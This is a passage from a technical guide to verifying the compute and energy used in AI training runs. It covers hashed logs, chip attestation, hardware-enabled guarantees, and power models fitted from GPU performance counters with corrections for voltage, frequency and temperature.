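If the operator gives the verifier a cryptographic hash of each day's logs during the run, the verifier can detect later changes to those logs. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and editing the file changes the result. The verifier can't tell from the hash whether the readings were accurate when the software wrote them.

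A verifier with access to the machines can also test the monitoring by running dcgmproftester, an Nvidia program that puts a known load on the chip, and checking whether the operator's logs record that load correctly. A pass is good evidence that the monitoring was accurate that day, but the training run may have ended months earlier.

Counters help least with mislabelled jobs. Generating synthetic data counts toward the EU total if the data is private but not if it is public, and the tensor cores do the same work in both cases. Workload classifiers can't tell the two apart either, so the verifier has to check the launch settings and what happened to the output.

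### What could make telemetry trustworthy

One improvement is for chips to sign their own readings. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip generates a cryptographic key pair, and the verifier receives the public key before measurement starts. The chip signs its measurements with the private key, so the verifier can confirm which chip produced them and that nobody has changed them since. A signature can't correct a reading that was already wrong when signed, or show that an operator left out logs from some of its chips.

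Some of the technology for this already exists. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks its firmware's signature at start-up. It can then produce an attestation report, which is signed evidence of its identity and security state. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support work spread over several chips, but Nvidia now offers a mode called Protected PCIe for eight-GPU Hopper systems. The example run would need 1,000 such systems, plus some way to show that they all worked on the same job.

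Attestation also provides little evidence of how many operations the chip performed, because it covers firmware and settings. On an H100 in CC-On mode, the operator can provide attestation but no performance counters.

An auditor with a full, signed record of the software and data loaded for training may be able to calculate the operations from the code, without counters. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security on signing such records with hardware keys. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. They also note that Nvidia didn't claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

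Privacy is a separate problem, because detailed telemetry can reveal how a developer trains its models. In McDougall and colleagues' system, GPUs encrypt their counter data so that a server can sum the results without reading any of them. This would make operators more willing to share telemetry, but the design assumes that participants send genuine data, so it would not make the telemetry more reliable.

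To make the counter itself trustworthy, O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter that counts arithmetic operations and tensor-core use, can't be reset by the user, and keeps its total when the power goes off. They suggest saving the value to permanent memory about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. Ansari puts on-chip metering in the "requires R&D" category, meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

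The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and issue signed receipts for the work done. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, their receipts would combine into one for X + Y + Z, and the operator could show that the sum is below a threshold without revealing the sum itself. An operator could also rule out an undeclared run on those machines by showing that the receipts for all their work and idle time add up to the data centre's full capacity.

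The enclosure is hard to build. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. An enclosure for an H100 would also have to dissipate up to 700 watts of heat. A tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves visible signs of interference, would be easier to build and would be enough for verification if inspectors can visit. An early FlexHEG prototype takes high-resolution power measurements, but it is far from a complete guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

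Building the hardware into new chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace older ones in frontier development. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034. It would be faster to retrofit servers, for example by replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. An attacker could disconnect such a card more easily than a processor built into the chip, so the enclosure would have to protect the connection as well.

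## Fitting a power model on a reference device

Secure on-chip meters are years away, so a verifier has to work with event counts from ordinary chips. To convert those counts into watts, the verifier needs a reference device (a second chip of the same type), a trusted meter and a set of test programs.

### The steps

1. Get a reference device of the same model as the operator's chips, with the same memory, cooling and power limit if possible. The verifier should control it fully. Kimpson and colleagues had to let their A100's clock speed vary because the platform didn't allow users to lock it.
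2. Choose calibration programs that load the chip in different ways, from idle to heavy arithmetic and heavy memory traffic. For a check on training, these should include real training jobs.
3. Run each program several times, recording the counters and the measured power with matching timestamps.
4. Divide each count by the number of clock cycles in the same interval.
5. Pick a few counters that follow power closely.
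6. Fit a regression, which finds the formula that best reproduces the measured power.
7. Test the formula on programs that played no part in the fit.

Step 4 is needed because raw counts depend on clock speed. Doubling the clock speed doubles the number of cycles per second and roughly doubles the number of instructions a program executes per second, so the number of instructions per cycle stays about the same. Nvidia's tensor and SM activity metrics are already shares of cycles, so they need no further division.

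Step 5 depends on which metrics the operator logged. Researchers can choose from hundreds of events, but a verifier checking a past run can only use what is in the logs. In four weeks of data from H100s at Aachen, Wassermann and colleagues found that counter-based GPU utilisation had a stronger linear relationship with power than the utilisation shown by nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard command-line tool. If the logs contain both, the verifier should use the counter-based metric.

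### The linear model and its coefficients

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

P = a₀ + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ

P is power in watts, and each r is an activity rate in events per cycle. The regression finds the coefficients a₀ to aₙ that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured power.

Suppose the fit on a reference H100 gives P = 120 + 500A + 310M, where P is power in watts, A is tensor activity and M is memory activity. For a chip with 55% tensor activity and 50% memory activity, the formula predicts 120 + 275 + 155 = 550 watts. With both activities at 100% it predicts 930 watts, which is impossible on a chip with a 700-watt limit. A linear model is only reliable for the kinds of load that were in the calibration data.

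The constant a₀ is the predicted power when every activity rate is zero. It covers leakage and the clock signal, which keeps switching while the chip is idle. It is only a rough measure of idle power, because its fitted value depends on which counters the model uses. In *Run-Time Power Modelling in Embedded GPUs with Dynamic Voltage and Frequency Scaling*, Nunez-Yanez, Nikov and colleagues (2020) fitted four versions of this model, each with a different set of four counters, to the GPU of a Jetson TX1, a small Nvidia board. At the same clock speed, the constants ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 watts.

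Each of the other coefficients is the increase in power, in watts, when its activity rate goes from 0 to 1 and the other rates stay the same. Dividing the coefficient by the clock frequency gives joules per event. This figure includes the energy used by the event and by anything that usually happens at the same time and has no counter in the model.

A coefficient can even be negative when the activity it measures doesn't save energy. The coefficient for cycles in which the GPU was busy was positive in one of the four TX1 models and negative in another. Nunez-Yanez and colleagues explain that busy cycles rise with the number of instructions, so the two counters carry much of the same information. If two rates were always equal, coefficients of 8 and −3 would predict the same power as 5 and 0, and both pairs would fit the data equally well. The negative value causes errors only when someone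 applies the model to a program in which the two rates diverge. For a program that keeps the GPU busy with few instructions, the model would predict too little power.

### A worked case on the Jetson AGX Xavier

Mazzola, Ara and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Power Modeling and Monitoring via Hardware Performance Counters Tracking*, followed most of these steps on the Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded board with an eight-core processor and a 512-core GPU. They ran 22 programs on the processor and ten on the GPU, three times each. They recorded the counters and the board's own power-sensor readings every 100 milliseconds.

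To choose counters, they first replayed each program until they had recorded every event the hardware could count. They fitted each event to power separately, dropped those without a statistically significant relationship, and ranked the rest by correlation with power. Because the GPU couldn't record some of the best counters at the same time, an algorithm went down the ranking and added a counter only if it could be recorded alongside those already chosen. Eight counters were the best compromise for the GPU. The most informative ones tracked use of the L2 cache and the execution of warps, which are groups of 32 threads that run together.

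Mazzola and colleagues fitted a separate model for the processor and the GPU at each clock frequency they studied, three for the processor and 14 for the GPU. Adding one processor model to one GPU model gives the combined power, so 17 small models cover 42 combinations of frequencies. They divided counts by time instead of cycles, which is equivalent when the frequency is fixed. They also required every coefficient to be zero or positive, which rules out negative energy use and makes the fit less sensitive to overlapping counters.

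The model had an average power error of 7.5% and an energy error of 1.3%, excluding GPU clocks of 600 MHz and below. At low GPU clocks, the processor can stall while it waits for the GPU, and the model doesn't capture that. Over all 42 combinations, the errors were 8.6% for power and 2.5% for energy. The exclusion matters little here because a training operator is unlikely to run GPUs at such low clocks.

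How they split the data matters more. They picked 70% of the readings at random to fit the model and tested it on the other 30%, so readings from the same programs probably ended up in both sets. The test shows that the model can predict held-out readings from programs it was fitted on, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would work on a new program.

Nunez-Yanez and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting their models on one suite of benchmark programs and testing them on another. The average error was still about 5%, but the errors were most noticeable at the highest power levels, and large training runs spend most of their time near the top of a chip's power range.

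### Why the energy error is smaller, and when it isn't

The two errors in the Xavier study answer different questions. Power error is usually given as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and energy error compares the totals:

MAPE = average of |predicted power − measured power| / measured power

energy error = |predicted energy − measured energy| / measured energy

Suppose a chip draws 500 watts for two minutes, and the model predicts 550 watts for the first minute and 450 for the second. The MAPE is 10%, but the energy error is zero because the two mistakes cancel.

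Random errors mostly cancel over a long run. Each chip in the 33-day example has 47,520 one-minute readings. If each prediction were off by about 10% and the errors were independent, the error in that chip's total energy would be about 0.05%.

Averaging a power model's predictions over more chips or a longer period doesn't remove a systematic bias. A model that predicts 5% too much power every minute still overestimates energy by 5% after 33 days, which is about 170 megawatt-hours on an estimate of 3,500.

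Training repeats nearly the same step for weeks, so the power model's error on that step recurs each time. If the model overestimates the step's power by 8%, the final energy figure is 8% too high. In the Xavier study, an overestimate for one program could cancel an underestimate for another, so a verifier shouldn't expect a 1.3% energy error for a single training job. The better guide is the model's error in average power over a whole program that it was not fitted on.

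One way to measure a power model's error on new programs is leave-one-out testing, which fits the model on all programs but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every program. The survey *Understanding GPU Power* (Bridges, Imam and Mintz, 2016) describes such a test by Chen and colleagues on 52 GPU programs. The linear model had an average error of 11.7%, while a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an average error of 7.8%. The activity data in that test came partly from a simulator and the GPU is long obsolete, so the exact figures won't carry over to an H100. A verifier could run the same test on a set of training jobs and use the largest errors to gauge how far off the estimate might be.

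### Energy tables and neural networks

Instead of fitting one formula to total power, researchers can measure the energy of each instruction separately. Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs*, did this for more than 40 instructions on four GPUs. They ran a loop a million times with several copies of an instruction inside it, then ran the same loop without those copies:

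energy per instruction = (energy with − energy without) / number of instructions

To estimate a program's energy, the verifier multiplies the count of each type of instruction by the energy one such instruction uses, sums the results, and adds the energy the chip uses regardless of activity. The same method works for units larger than instructions. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language-model training and inference, uses 0.70 picojoules for each 16-bit matrix operation on an A100 and about 105 picojoules, or roughly 150 times as much, for each byte moved to or from main memory.

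A table's entries have a physical meaning, so it may work better on programs unlike those used for calibration. But the entries depend on how the test was run. On a Volta GPU, Arafa and colleagues measured about 0.001 microjoules for an integer addition when the compiler optimised the code and 0.24 microjoules when it didn't, roughly 200 times as much. They also ran only a single thread, which is very different from fully loading the chip.

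The bigger obstacle for a verifier is that using a table requires counts of instructions and bytes, which routine logs rarely contain. A regression can instead use the activity percentages directly.

Both methods can also give the right total when their estimates of its parts are wrong. An overestimate of memory energy can offset an underestimate of arithmetic energy, but the errors no longer cancel in a program with a different mix of the two. *TokenJoule* guards against this by checking predicted activity before using any energy figures. Across 151 runs, its activity predictions (bytes moved and matrix operations, not energy) differed from the hardware counters by an average of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100.

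Neural networks can capture effects that a weighted sum misses, such as power levelling off as a unit approaches full use. Bridges and colleagues describe a network that Song and colleagues trained in 2013, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of four units. It beat linear models on 19 of 20 test programs, often with a third of their error.

That network has 69 adjustable parameters, compared with 11 for a linear model with the same inputs. Mei, Wang and Chu (2016), in *A Survey and Measurement Study of GPU DVFS on Energy Conservation*, note that networks need much more training data. Mazzola and colleagues avoided networks partly because they take longer to evaluate, but a verifier working from old logs has plenty of time. The more serious problem arises when an operator challenges an estimate. Both sides can see how many watts each counter adds to a linear estimate, but it is much harder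 to explain why a network gave 550 watts and not 500. A sensible compromise is to fit both models and investigate any job on which they disagree.

### Measuring power on the reference device

Any error in the reference measurement carries over into the fitted coefficients. If the reference chip's sensor reads 5% low, the model will predict about 5% too little power, and the test in step 7 won't reveal the error because it compares the model with the same sensor. The Xavier results have this limitation because both the fit and the test used the board's own sensors.

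Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, examined the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. The A100's sensor updates every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages the power over only 25 of them, so it misses any change in the other 75. The H100's "instant" reading works the same way. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's power.

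When Yang and colleagues ran nine workloads once each and accepted the reported values, the energy error averaged 39.27%. More careful practice cut it to 4.89%. These averages combine tests on an A100 and on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, at two sensor settings. The careful method was:

- run the program at least 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds
- on cards that sample only part of the time, insert eight short delays so that the sampling window falls on different parts of the program
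- repeat the whole trial four times with random pauses between trials
- discard readings from the period when power is still rising, and shift the rest to allow for the sensor's delay

A training job that runs for hours gets much of this benefit automatically because the sampling window eventually lands on every part of the training step, so the sampling gap is mostly a problem for short calibration programs.

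The remaining error of about 5% doesn't shrink with repetition. It probably comes from small manufacturing differences in the resistor that the sensor uses to measure current. On the A100, the readings were 5.43% too low even with careful measurement. If that card had been the reference device for the example, an estimate of 3,500 megawatt-hours would mean the true figure was about 3,700.

Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts for power readings, but Yang and colleagues found that the error is closer to ±5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. The documented figure doesn't cover the running energy total that cards such as the A100 keep, so a verifier who wants to use that total has to test it against a meter.

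On each card, sensor readings are almost perfectly linear in true power, so a verifier can measure the slope and offset once and correct every later reading from that card. Yang and colleagues found no pattern in the errors by model or manufacturer, so the correction doesn't transfer to other cards. Across 8,000 chips the individual errors may largely average out, but that isn't guaranteed.

It is better to fit the model to an external meter from the start. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in parts. It measures the power that reaches a plug-in card through its slot and its cables. The module for a 12-volt, 20-amp cable is off by at most 5 watts, about 2% of the 240 watts the cable can carry. The 700-watt H100s in the example are modules that plug into a server's baseboard,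 so measuring them would take different hardware.

### When nobody has measured the energy

Without a reference measurement, part of a chip's power use can go unmeasured. Nvidia's recent GB10 chip combines 20 processor cores with a GPU and is sold in small desktop machines for running AI. In *The Energy Blind Spot*, Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) tried seven possible energy-measurement interfaces on an ASUS computer with this chip and found a power reading for the GPU but none for the processor cores.

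The cores have performance counters for more than 70 kinds of event. During five seconds of idling, the ten fast cores ran 332 million cycles and the ten efficient cores ran 174 million. Panigrahy and Tyagi could not tell whether a fast core used twice as much energy per cycle as an efficient one or five times as much. They concluded that converting such counts into energy with a bounded error requires measured energy to calibrate against.

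Without measured power, the counts can't determine the coefficients in the linear formula. Doubling every coefficient would double the energy estimate, but the counts would fit both versions equally well. Collecting more counts or more precise ones doesn't help.

An external meter would solve part of the problem. Panigrahy and Tyagi suggest using one to measure the whole machine's power, then subtracting the GPU's reported power. The remainder is the combined power of the processor cores, memory and everything else, and it includes the errors of both measurements.

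The verifier can therefore estimate energy even if the operator's machines lack a power sensor, as long as somebody can measure another device of the same type. If the operator designed its own accelerator and won't release one for testing, the verifier can't get an energy figure from counts alone.

### Activity the counters miss

Even with a perfect meter, the model can only account for activity that its counters record. *Statistical power modeling of GPU kernels using performance counters* (Nagasaka, Maruyama and colleagues, 2010) presented one of the earliest GPU power models, a linear model fitted to 49 GPU programs using 13 counters. It was accurate for many of them, with an average error of 4.7%. But it badly underestimated the power used by programs that read memory through the texture cache, a part of the chip designed for images, because the GPU had no counter for those reads. Nunez-Yanez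 and colleagues put the error for such programs at up to 50%.

A low average error doesn't rule out a gap like this. According to Mei and colleagues, the constant term contributed about 70% of the power in Nagasaka and colleagues' model. With a constant that large, a model could miss a third of the activity-dependent power and still be only 10% wrong overall.

On current chips, the values being multiplied affect power more than anything else that lacks a counter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bhalachandra and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with fixed values and with random ones, and the random values drew 67% more power. If the verifier fills the calibration matrices with zeros or repeated numbers, the coefficients will be too low for real training, while random numbers may make them too high.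 The safest choice is to calibrate with weights and data from a real model of a similar kind.

The verifier can find some missing counters by sorting the test programs by error. For instance, if the model underestimates every job with heavy traffic between chips, it probably needs a term for NVLink. This error can't appear on a reference device with only one GPU, so for a run like the example, the reference device should be a complete eight-GPU server.

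## Correcting for voltage, frequency and temperature

A power model fitted on a metered reference device can still give wrong estimates if the operator's chips ran at a different clock frequency or voltage. Switching power is proportional to frequency and to the square of voltage, so every coefficient in the fitted formula depends on the frequency and voltage at which the reference device ran.

In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on A100s at several fixed clock speeds. At 1,170 MHz, the job used 22% less energy than at the maximum of 1,410 MHz and took 18% longer. Average power was therefore 0.78 / 1.18, or 66%, of its level at full speed, although the clock was only 17% slower.

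The job needed almost the same number of clock cycles at both speeds, so its activity per cycle barely changed. A model fitted at 1,410 MHz would predict nearly the same power for both speeds and overestimate power at 1,170 MHz by about half. Scaling the prediction by frequency would still leave it about a quarter too high. Lower voltage probably explains most of the remaining error.

Data-centre chips also change their clocks automatically. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) explains that an H100 may slow its clock as it approaches its 700-watt limit. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) says that automatic control otherwise aims for the highest clock that power and temperature allow. Users can request a frequency but can't set the voltage directly. *Minos* (2026) points out that even the requested frequency may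 be only an upper bound, below which the chip keeps adjusting its clock. GPU makers haven't published the rules their chips follow, so the verifier needs logs of the actual clocks, not just the operator's settings.

### The Tegra TX1 study

Nunez-Yanez and colleagues built their four-counter power models for the GPU in Nvidia's Tegra TX1, the chip on the Jetson TX1 board. They covered 13 operating points, including 76 MHz at 0.82 volts and 998 MHz at 1.07 volts. They fitted the models on 18 programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite and tested them on ten from Nvidia's CUDA SDK. They collected about 12,000 samples, one every half second, and ran the fan at full speed to limit temperature changes.

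The initial approach used a separate model for each operating point. Each model had four coefficients and a constant, for a total of 65 numbers across all the models. The most accurate version used counts of instructions, writes to main memory, busy cycles and active warps, and its average error was just under 5%.

Separate models take days of measurement and can't handle voltage changes at a fixed frequency, which happen on the TX1. Nunez-Yanez and colleagues therefore tried a unified model, which fits the coefficients at one reference point and scales the result to the others. Its average error was also about 5%, in tests where power ranged from below 1 watt to over 13 watts.

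### The scaling formula

The unified model first predicts power at the reference point from the counters. It then scales the switching part and the static part separately:

P_x = (P_ref − P_static) · (f_x / f_ref) · (V_x / V_ref)² + P_static · (V_x / V_ref)²

P_ref is the predicted power at the reference frequency f_ref and voltage V_ref, and P_x is the power at the new frequency f_x and voltage V_x. P_static is static power at the reference voltage, and it has no frequency term because a chip leaks current even when its clock stops. The paper's general version of the formula has the ratios upside down, so the numerical version is the one to use.

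Suppose the counters imply 2.0 watts at 380 MHz and 0.82 volts, of which 0.21 watts is static. At 998 MHz and 1.07 volts, the frequency ratio is 2.63 and the squared voltage ratio is 1.70:

(2.0 − 0.21) × 2.63 × 1.70 + 0.21 × 1.70 ≈ 8.4 watts

A verifier who corrected for frequency but ignored voltage would get 1.79 × 2.63 + 0.21 = 4.9 watts, which is 41% too low.

The TX1's software can't stop the GPU's clock, so Nunez-Yanez and colleagues had to infer static power. They measured idle power at each clock setting. The lowest few settings all run at 0.82 volts, and across them idle power rises linearly with frequency. Extending that line to 0 MHz gives a static power of 0.21 watts at 23 °C.

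Idle power is a poor substitute for static power because it includes the power used by the clock signal. At 380 MHz, the fitted model predicts 0.77 watts with no activity. If the verifier used 0.77 watts as the static part in the example, the result would be 6.8 watts instead of 8.4.

### Choosing the reference point

Nunez-Yanez and colleagues tried reference points, which they call anchors, at 76, 380 and 998 MHz. The low and high anchors worked best at their own frequencies but became much less accurate further away. The 380 MHz anchor matched the separate models almost exactly.

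This is probably because, under the formula, going from 76 to 998 MHz multiplies switching power by about 22, so an error of 0.02 watts at the 76 MHz anchor becomes 0.45 watts. From 380 MHz the multiplier is 4.5, and the same error becomes 0.09 watts. The high anchor's weakness is that static power at 1.07 volts takes an extra step to infer, and an error in it matters more at low clocks, where static power is a larger share of the total.

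The verifier should anchor the model near the clock frequency the operator's chips ran at for most of the training run. The middle of the chip's frequency range is a sensible choice only if the logs aren't available yet.

### Temperature

At a fixed voltage of 0.82 volts, Nunez-Yanez and colleagues changed the fan speed and repeated the idle measurements. They found that static power on the TX1 was roughly

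P_static = 0.0849 + 0.0051 · T

with T in degrees Celsius and power in watts. That gives 0.20 watts at 23 °C and 0.39 watts at 60 °C. Leakage actually rises exponentially with temperature, so the straight line is only reliable over the range they tested.

Temperature alone changed total power by more than 20% when workload, voltage and frequency were held constant. The models that ignored temperature became much less accurate when the board heated up. A version that used the equation above to replace static power at the reference temperature with static power at the actual temperature stayed about as accurate as before.

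Temperature has a smaller percentage effect on a busy chip, because leakage doesn't grow with activity. Warming the chip from 23 to 60 °C adds about 9% to the power in the 2.0-watt example but only 4% for the same workload at 998 MHz. These figures don't apply to an H100, so the verifier would have to repeat the test on the reference device. The simplest precaution is to calibrate at the temperature shown in the operator's logs.

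The type of cooling may also affect a model's accuracy. *Wattchmen* (2026) tested an existing energy model, AccelWattch, on Nvidia V100s and found an average error of 32% on air-cooled cards and 17% on water-cooled ones. Wattchmen's own model had an error of 14% on both. The two groups of cards may also have differed in ways other than cooling.

### Predicting power at other clocks without knowing the voltage

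The TX1 formula needs a voltage for every clock setting, but many GPUs don't report one. Guerreiro, Ilic and colleagues (2018), in *GPGPU Power Modeling for Multi-Domain Voltage-Frequency Scaling*, treated voltage as another unknown to fit. For the part of the GPU that runs on the core clock, their formula is

P_core = β₀V + V²f · (β₁ + ω₁U₁ + … + ωₙUₙ)

V is voltage relative to its value at the reference point, and each U is the utilisation of one unit, from 0 to 1. The β₀ term is static power, and the β₁ term is switching power that doesn't depend on the workload. Memory has its own clock and a similar formula. Modelling it separately matters because programs use memory differently. When Guerreiro and colleagues cut the memory clock of a GTX Titan X from 3,505 to 810 MHz, one program's power fell by 52% and another's by 24%.

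To fit the model, they wrote 83 small programs that each stress particular parts of the chip. They measured power at every clock setting but recorded counters at only one. The fit then proceeds as follows:

1. Assume the voltage is the same at three clock settings, and fit the coefficients to power measured there.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed. For each clock, find the voltage that best reproduces the measured power, without letting voltage fall as the clock rises.
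3. Refit the coefficients using those voltages and the data from all clocks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

This took about 30 seconds on a laptop processor. The inferred voltage stayed flat at low clock speeds and then rose steadily, which agreed with direct readings on the two GPUs where third-party tools could read the voltage.

On 26 programs not used in the fit, the average errors were 6.9%, 6.0% and 12.4% on three GPUs. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the 12.4% error to less accurate counters on the oldest card. On the Titan X, the error grew from 4.9% near the reference setting to 8.7% at the lowest memory clock.

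The same team went on to test scaling factors, in *Modeling and Decoupling the GPU Power Consumption for Cross-Domain DVFS* (2019). A scaling factor is the ratio between the model's predictions at two operating points, and it multiplies a real power measurement:

power at x = measured power at reference × (model's power at x / model's power at reference)

Suppose the model predicts 550 watts at the reference clock and 440 watts at a lower one, but a meter shows 520 watts at the reference clock. The corrected estimate for the lower clock is 520 × 440 / 550 = 416 watts. Any error that affects both predictions by the same percentage cancels. With this correction, average errors fell from 6.4–9.9% to 2.4–4.6%. The corrected averages include the reference points, where the method makes the error zero.

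A verifier without a trusted power reading from the operator's run can still use this method if the operator hands over the training code. The verifier can get the measurement by running some steps on the metered reference device, but must trust that those steps match the original run.

If the verifier has the program's code, it could predict scaling factors without counters. *GPU Static Modeling using PTX with Deep Structured Learning* describes a neural network that does this from the program's instruction sequence, with an average error of 7.9% on a Tesla T4, a data-centre card. The network predicts only the ratio of power between clock settings, so the verifier still needs a measurement to convert that ratio into watts.

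Dutta, Adhinarayanan and Feng (2018) used machine learning instead of the power formula in *GPU Power Prediction via Ensemble Machine Learning for DVFS Space Exploration*. They collected power and utilisation data from 13 programs on a Quadro P4000 workstation card, which has 288 combinations of core and memory clock. They then predicted the power of ten other programs from counters recorded at one setting. The best single method had an average error of 4.5%. A neural network had an average error of 15%, which they attribute to too little training data. Averaging three simpler methods reduced the average error to 3.5%, with a maximum of about 11%.

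Unlike scaling factors, this approach needs no power reading for the program under test. But Dutta and colleagues appear to have chosen the three methods by their errors on the same ten test programs, so 3.5% may be optimistic.

| Remedy | Measurements on the reference device | Average error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each operating point | Counters and power at every point | Just under 5% | No prediction for a point outside the set |
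| One model scaled by frequency and voltage | Counters and power at one point, idle power at several, and the voltages | About 5% | Needs the voltage |
| One model with inferred voltage | Counters at one point, power at all of them | 6.0–12.4% | Error grows away from the reference point |
| Scaling factors | As in the row above, plus power for the operator's own job at one point | 2.4–4.6% | Needs the operator's code |
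| Average of learned models | Counters and power at many points | 3.5% | Harder to explain if the operator objects |

The errors were measured on different chips and programs, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For a training run, the model with inferred voltage is the best starting point, because it doesn't need voltage logs and its terms have a physical meaning. If the operator supplies the code, the verifier can then add a scaling factor.

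Each of these tests used the same GPU for fitting and testing. Guerreiro and colleagues also applied their Titan X model to a GTX 980, which has the same internal design but two-thirds as many multiprocessors. Multiplying every coefficient by two-thirds gave an average error of 14.3%, because some parts of the chip don't shrink in proportion. Adjusting the constant terms to the GTX 980's measured idle power cut the error to 7.7%, so even one power reading from the target chip model is worth getting.

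### Tests on data-centre GPUs

Most of the cards in these studies are gaming or workstation models, but more recent tests cover data-centre GPUs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DSO*, locked a V100's clock at ten or more settings between 705 and 1,380 MHz. They used activity metrics from DCGM, Nvidia's cluster-monitoring service, so their inputs resemble what an operator would have logged. On 20 programs outside the training set, the average power error was 6.9% with DCGM metrics alone and 4.9% with instruction counts from the programs' code added.

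*DEFT* (Chen, 2026) extended the inferred-voltage method to two newer data-centre cards, the L4 and L40S. The model's average power error was 8.1% across four scientific applications and the full range of clocks tested. On an A100, *EnergAIzer* (2026) had an error of 6–9% when given the voltage and idle power at each frequency.

These results suggest that a verifier should allow for roughly 5–10% error in power after correcting for clock frequency. None of the three tests used an H100 with locked clocks or covered a long training run on thousands of chips.

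The sustained load of heavy training can also trigger the hardware's power limit, which overrides the clocks the software requested, as happened when Chen tried a mixture-of-experts workload. A verifier may therefore be unable to reproduce the operator's clock by locking it on the reference device. Setting the same power limit and letting the clock vary would be closer to the original conditions.

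A power limit can also make the estimate easier. *Going green* (Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues, 2022) reports that when three GPUs ran a program that fully occupied the chip, their power settled at whatever limit was set. If the logs show that a chip was slowing its clock because of its power limit, the limit is a good estimate of its power during that time. The verifier should then replace any higher prediction from the counters with the limit.

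### What to do when the voltage is hidden

The verifier should first check whether the reference device reports its voltage. In 2022, Schoonhoven and colleagues could read it with Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool, but only on cards of the A100's generation and with fairly recent drivers. On the A100, voltage stayed constant up to about 1,025 MHz, or 72% of the maximum clock, and then rose. The verifier can therefore correct the core's switching power for frequency alone up to that point, but needs the voltage as well at higher frequencies.

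If the reference device reports voltage, the verifier can record it at each clock frequency under load and build a voltage–frequency table. The verifier can then use the table to look up a voltage for each clock reading in the operator's logs. The verifier should measure the voltages at several temperatures, in case the chip uses more than one voltage at the same frequency, as the TX1 does.

If no voltage-frequency table is available, the verifier can infer one from power measurements. Schoonhoven and colleagues measured a GPU's power draw at a few evenly spaced clocks while running a program that fully loads it. They assumed that voltage is constant up to a threshold clock and then rises linearly, and fitted the threshold and slope to the measurements. This gives relative voltage, which is enough for the scaling formula. On the A100, the fitted model put the most efficient clock at 985 MHz,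 close to the bend they had observed at 1,025 MHz.

A table from one reference device may not suit every chip. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found notable differences between individual H100s and H200s at the same power limits, although each GPU's own results varied by less than 5%. Measuring several reference devices would show how large the differences are.

The method of setting the clock also matters. When Guerreiro and colleagues used Nvidia's management library, voltage was flat and then rose. When they used a desktop settings tool on other cards, voltage stayed constant. The verifier should set the clock the same way the operator does.

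If none of this is possible, the verifier has to widen the error range. Switching power varies with the square of voltage, so a voltage known only to within 5% makes it uncertain by about 10%. An estimate of 550 watts would become a range of roughly 495 to 605 watts if all of it were switching power. Because this error is systematic, a longer run doesn't narrow the range. For the TX1 example, a verifier who knew only that the voltage was between 0.82 and 1.07 volts would have to report 4.9 to 8.4 watts.

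### What to log, and how often

The verifier's original request for clocks, voltage, temperature and power limits covers most of the data needed for the correction. The verifier should also ask how long each chip spent in each range of core clock speeds, with busy and idle periods counted separately, and whether any software changed the clocks during training.

Clock frequencies can change faster than routine monitoring can record. Braga and colleagues measured an average switching time of 8.4 milliseconds on the A100 and 32 milliseconds on the GH200. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that most worst-case switching times on the GH200 were below 100 milliseconds. Chen counted 531 clock changes during one benchmark under automatic control.

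The verifier needs only the share of time the chip spends at each clock speed. For a steady training run, it should be enough to read the clock once a second and report each minute how long it spent in each frequency band. A single average loses little information if the clock stays within a narrow range. In the Llama 3 test, a chip that split its time equally between 1,170 and 1,410 MHz would average 83% of full-speed power. Measured power at the midpoint, 1,290 MHz, was 87%, so using the average clock would overestimate power by about 4% of the full-speed figure.

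An average clock frequency that includes idle time gives the right cycle count but can lead to the wrong voltage, because the chip may never have run at that frequency. The verifier should look up the voltage using the clock frequency while the chip was busy.

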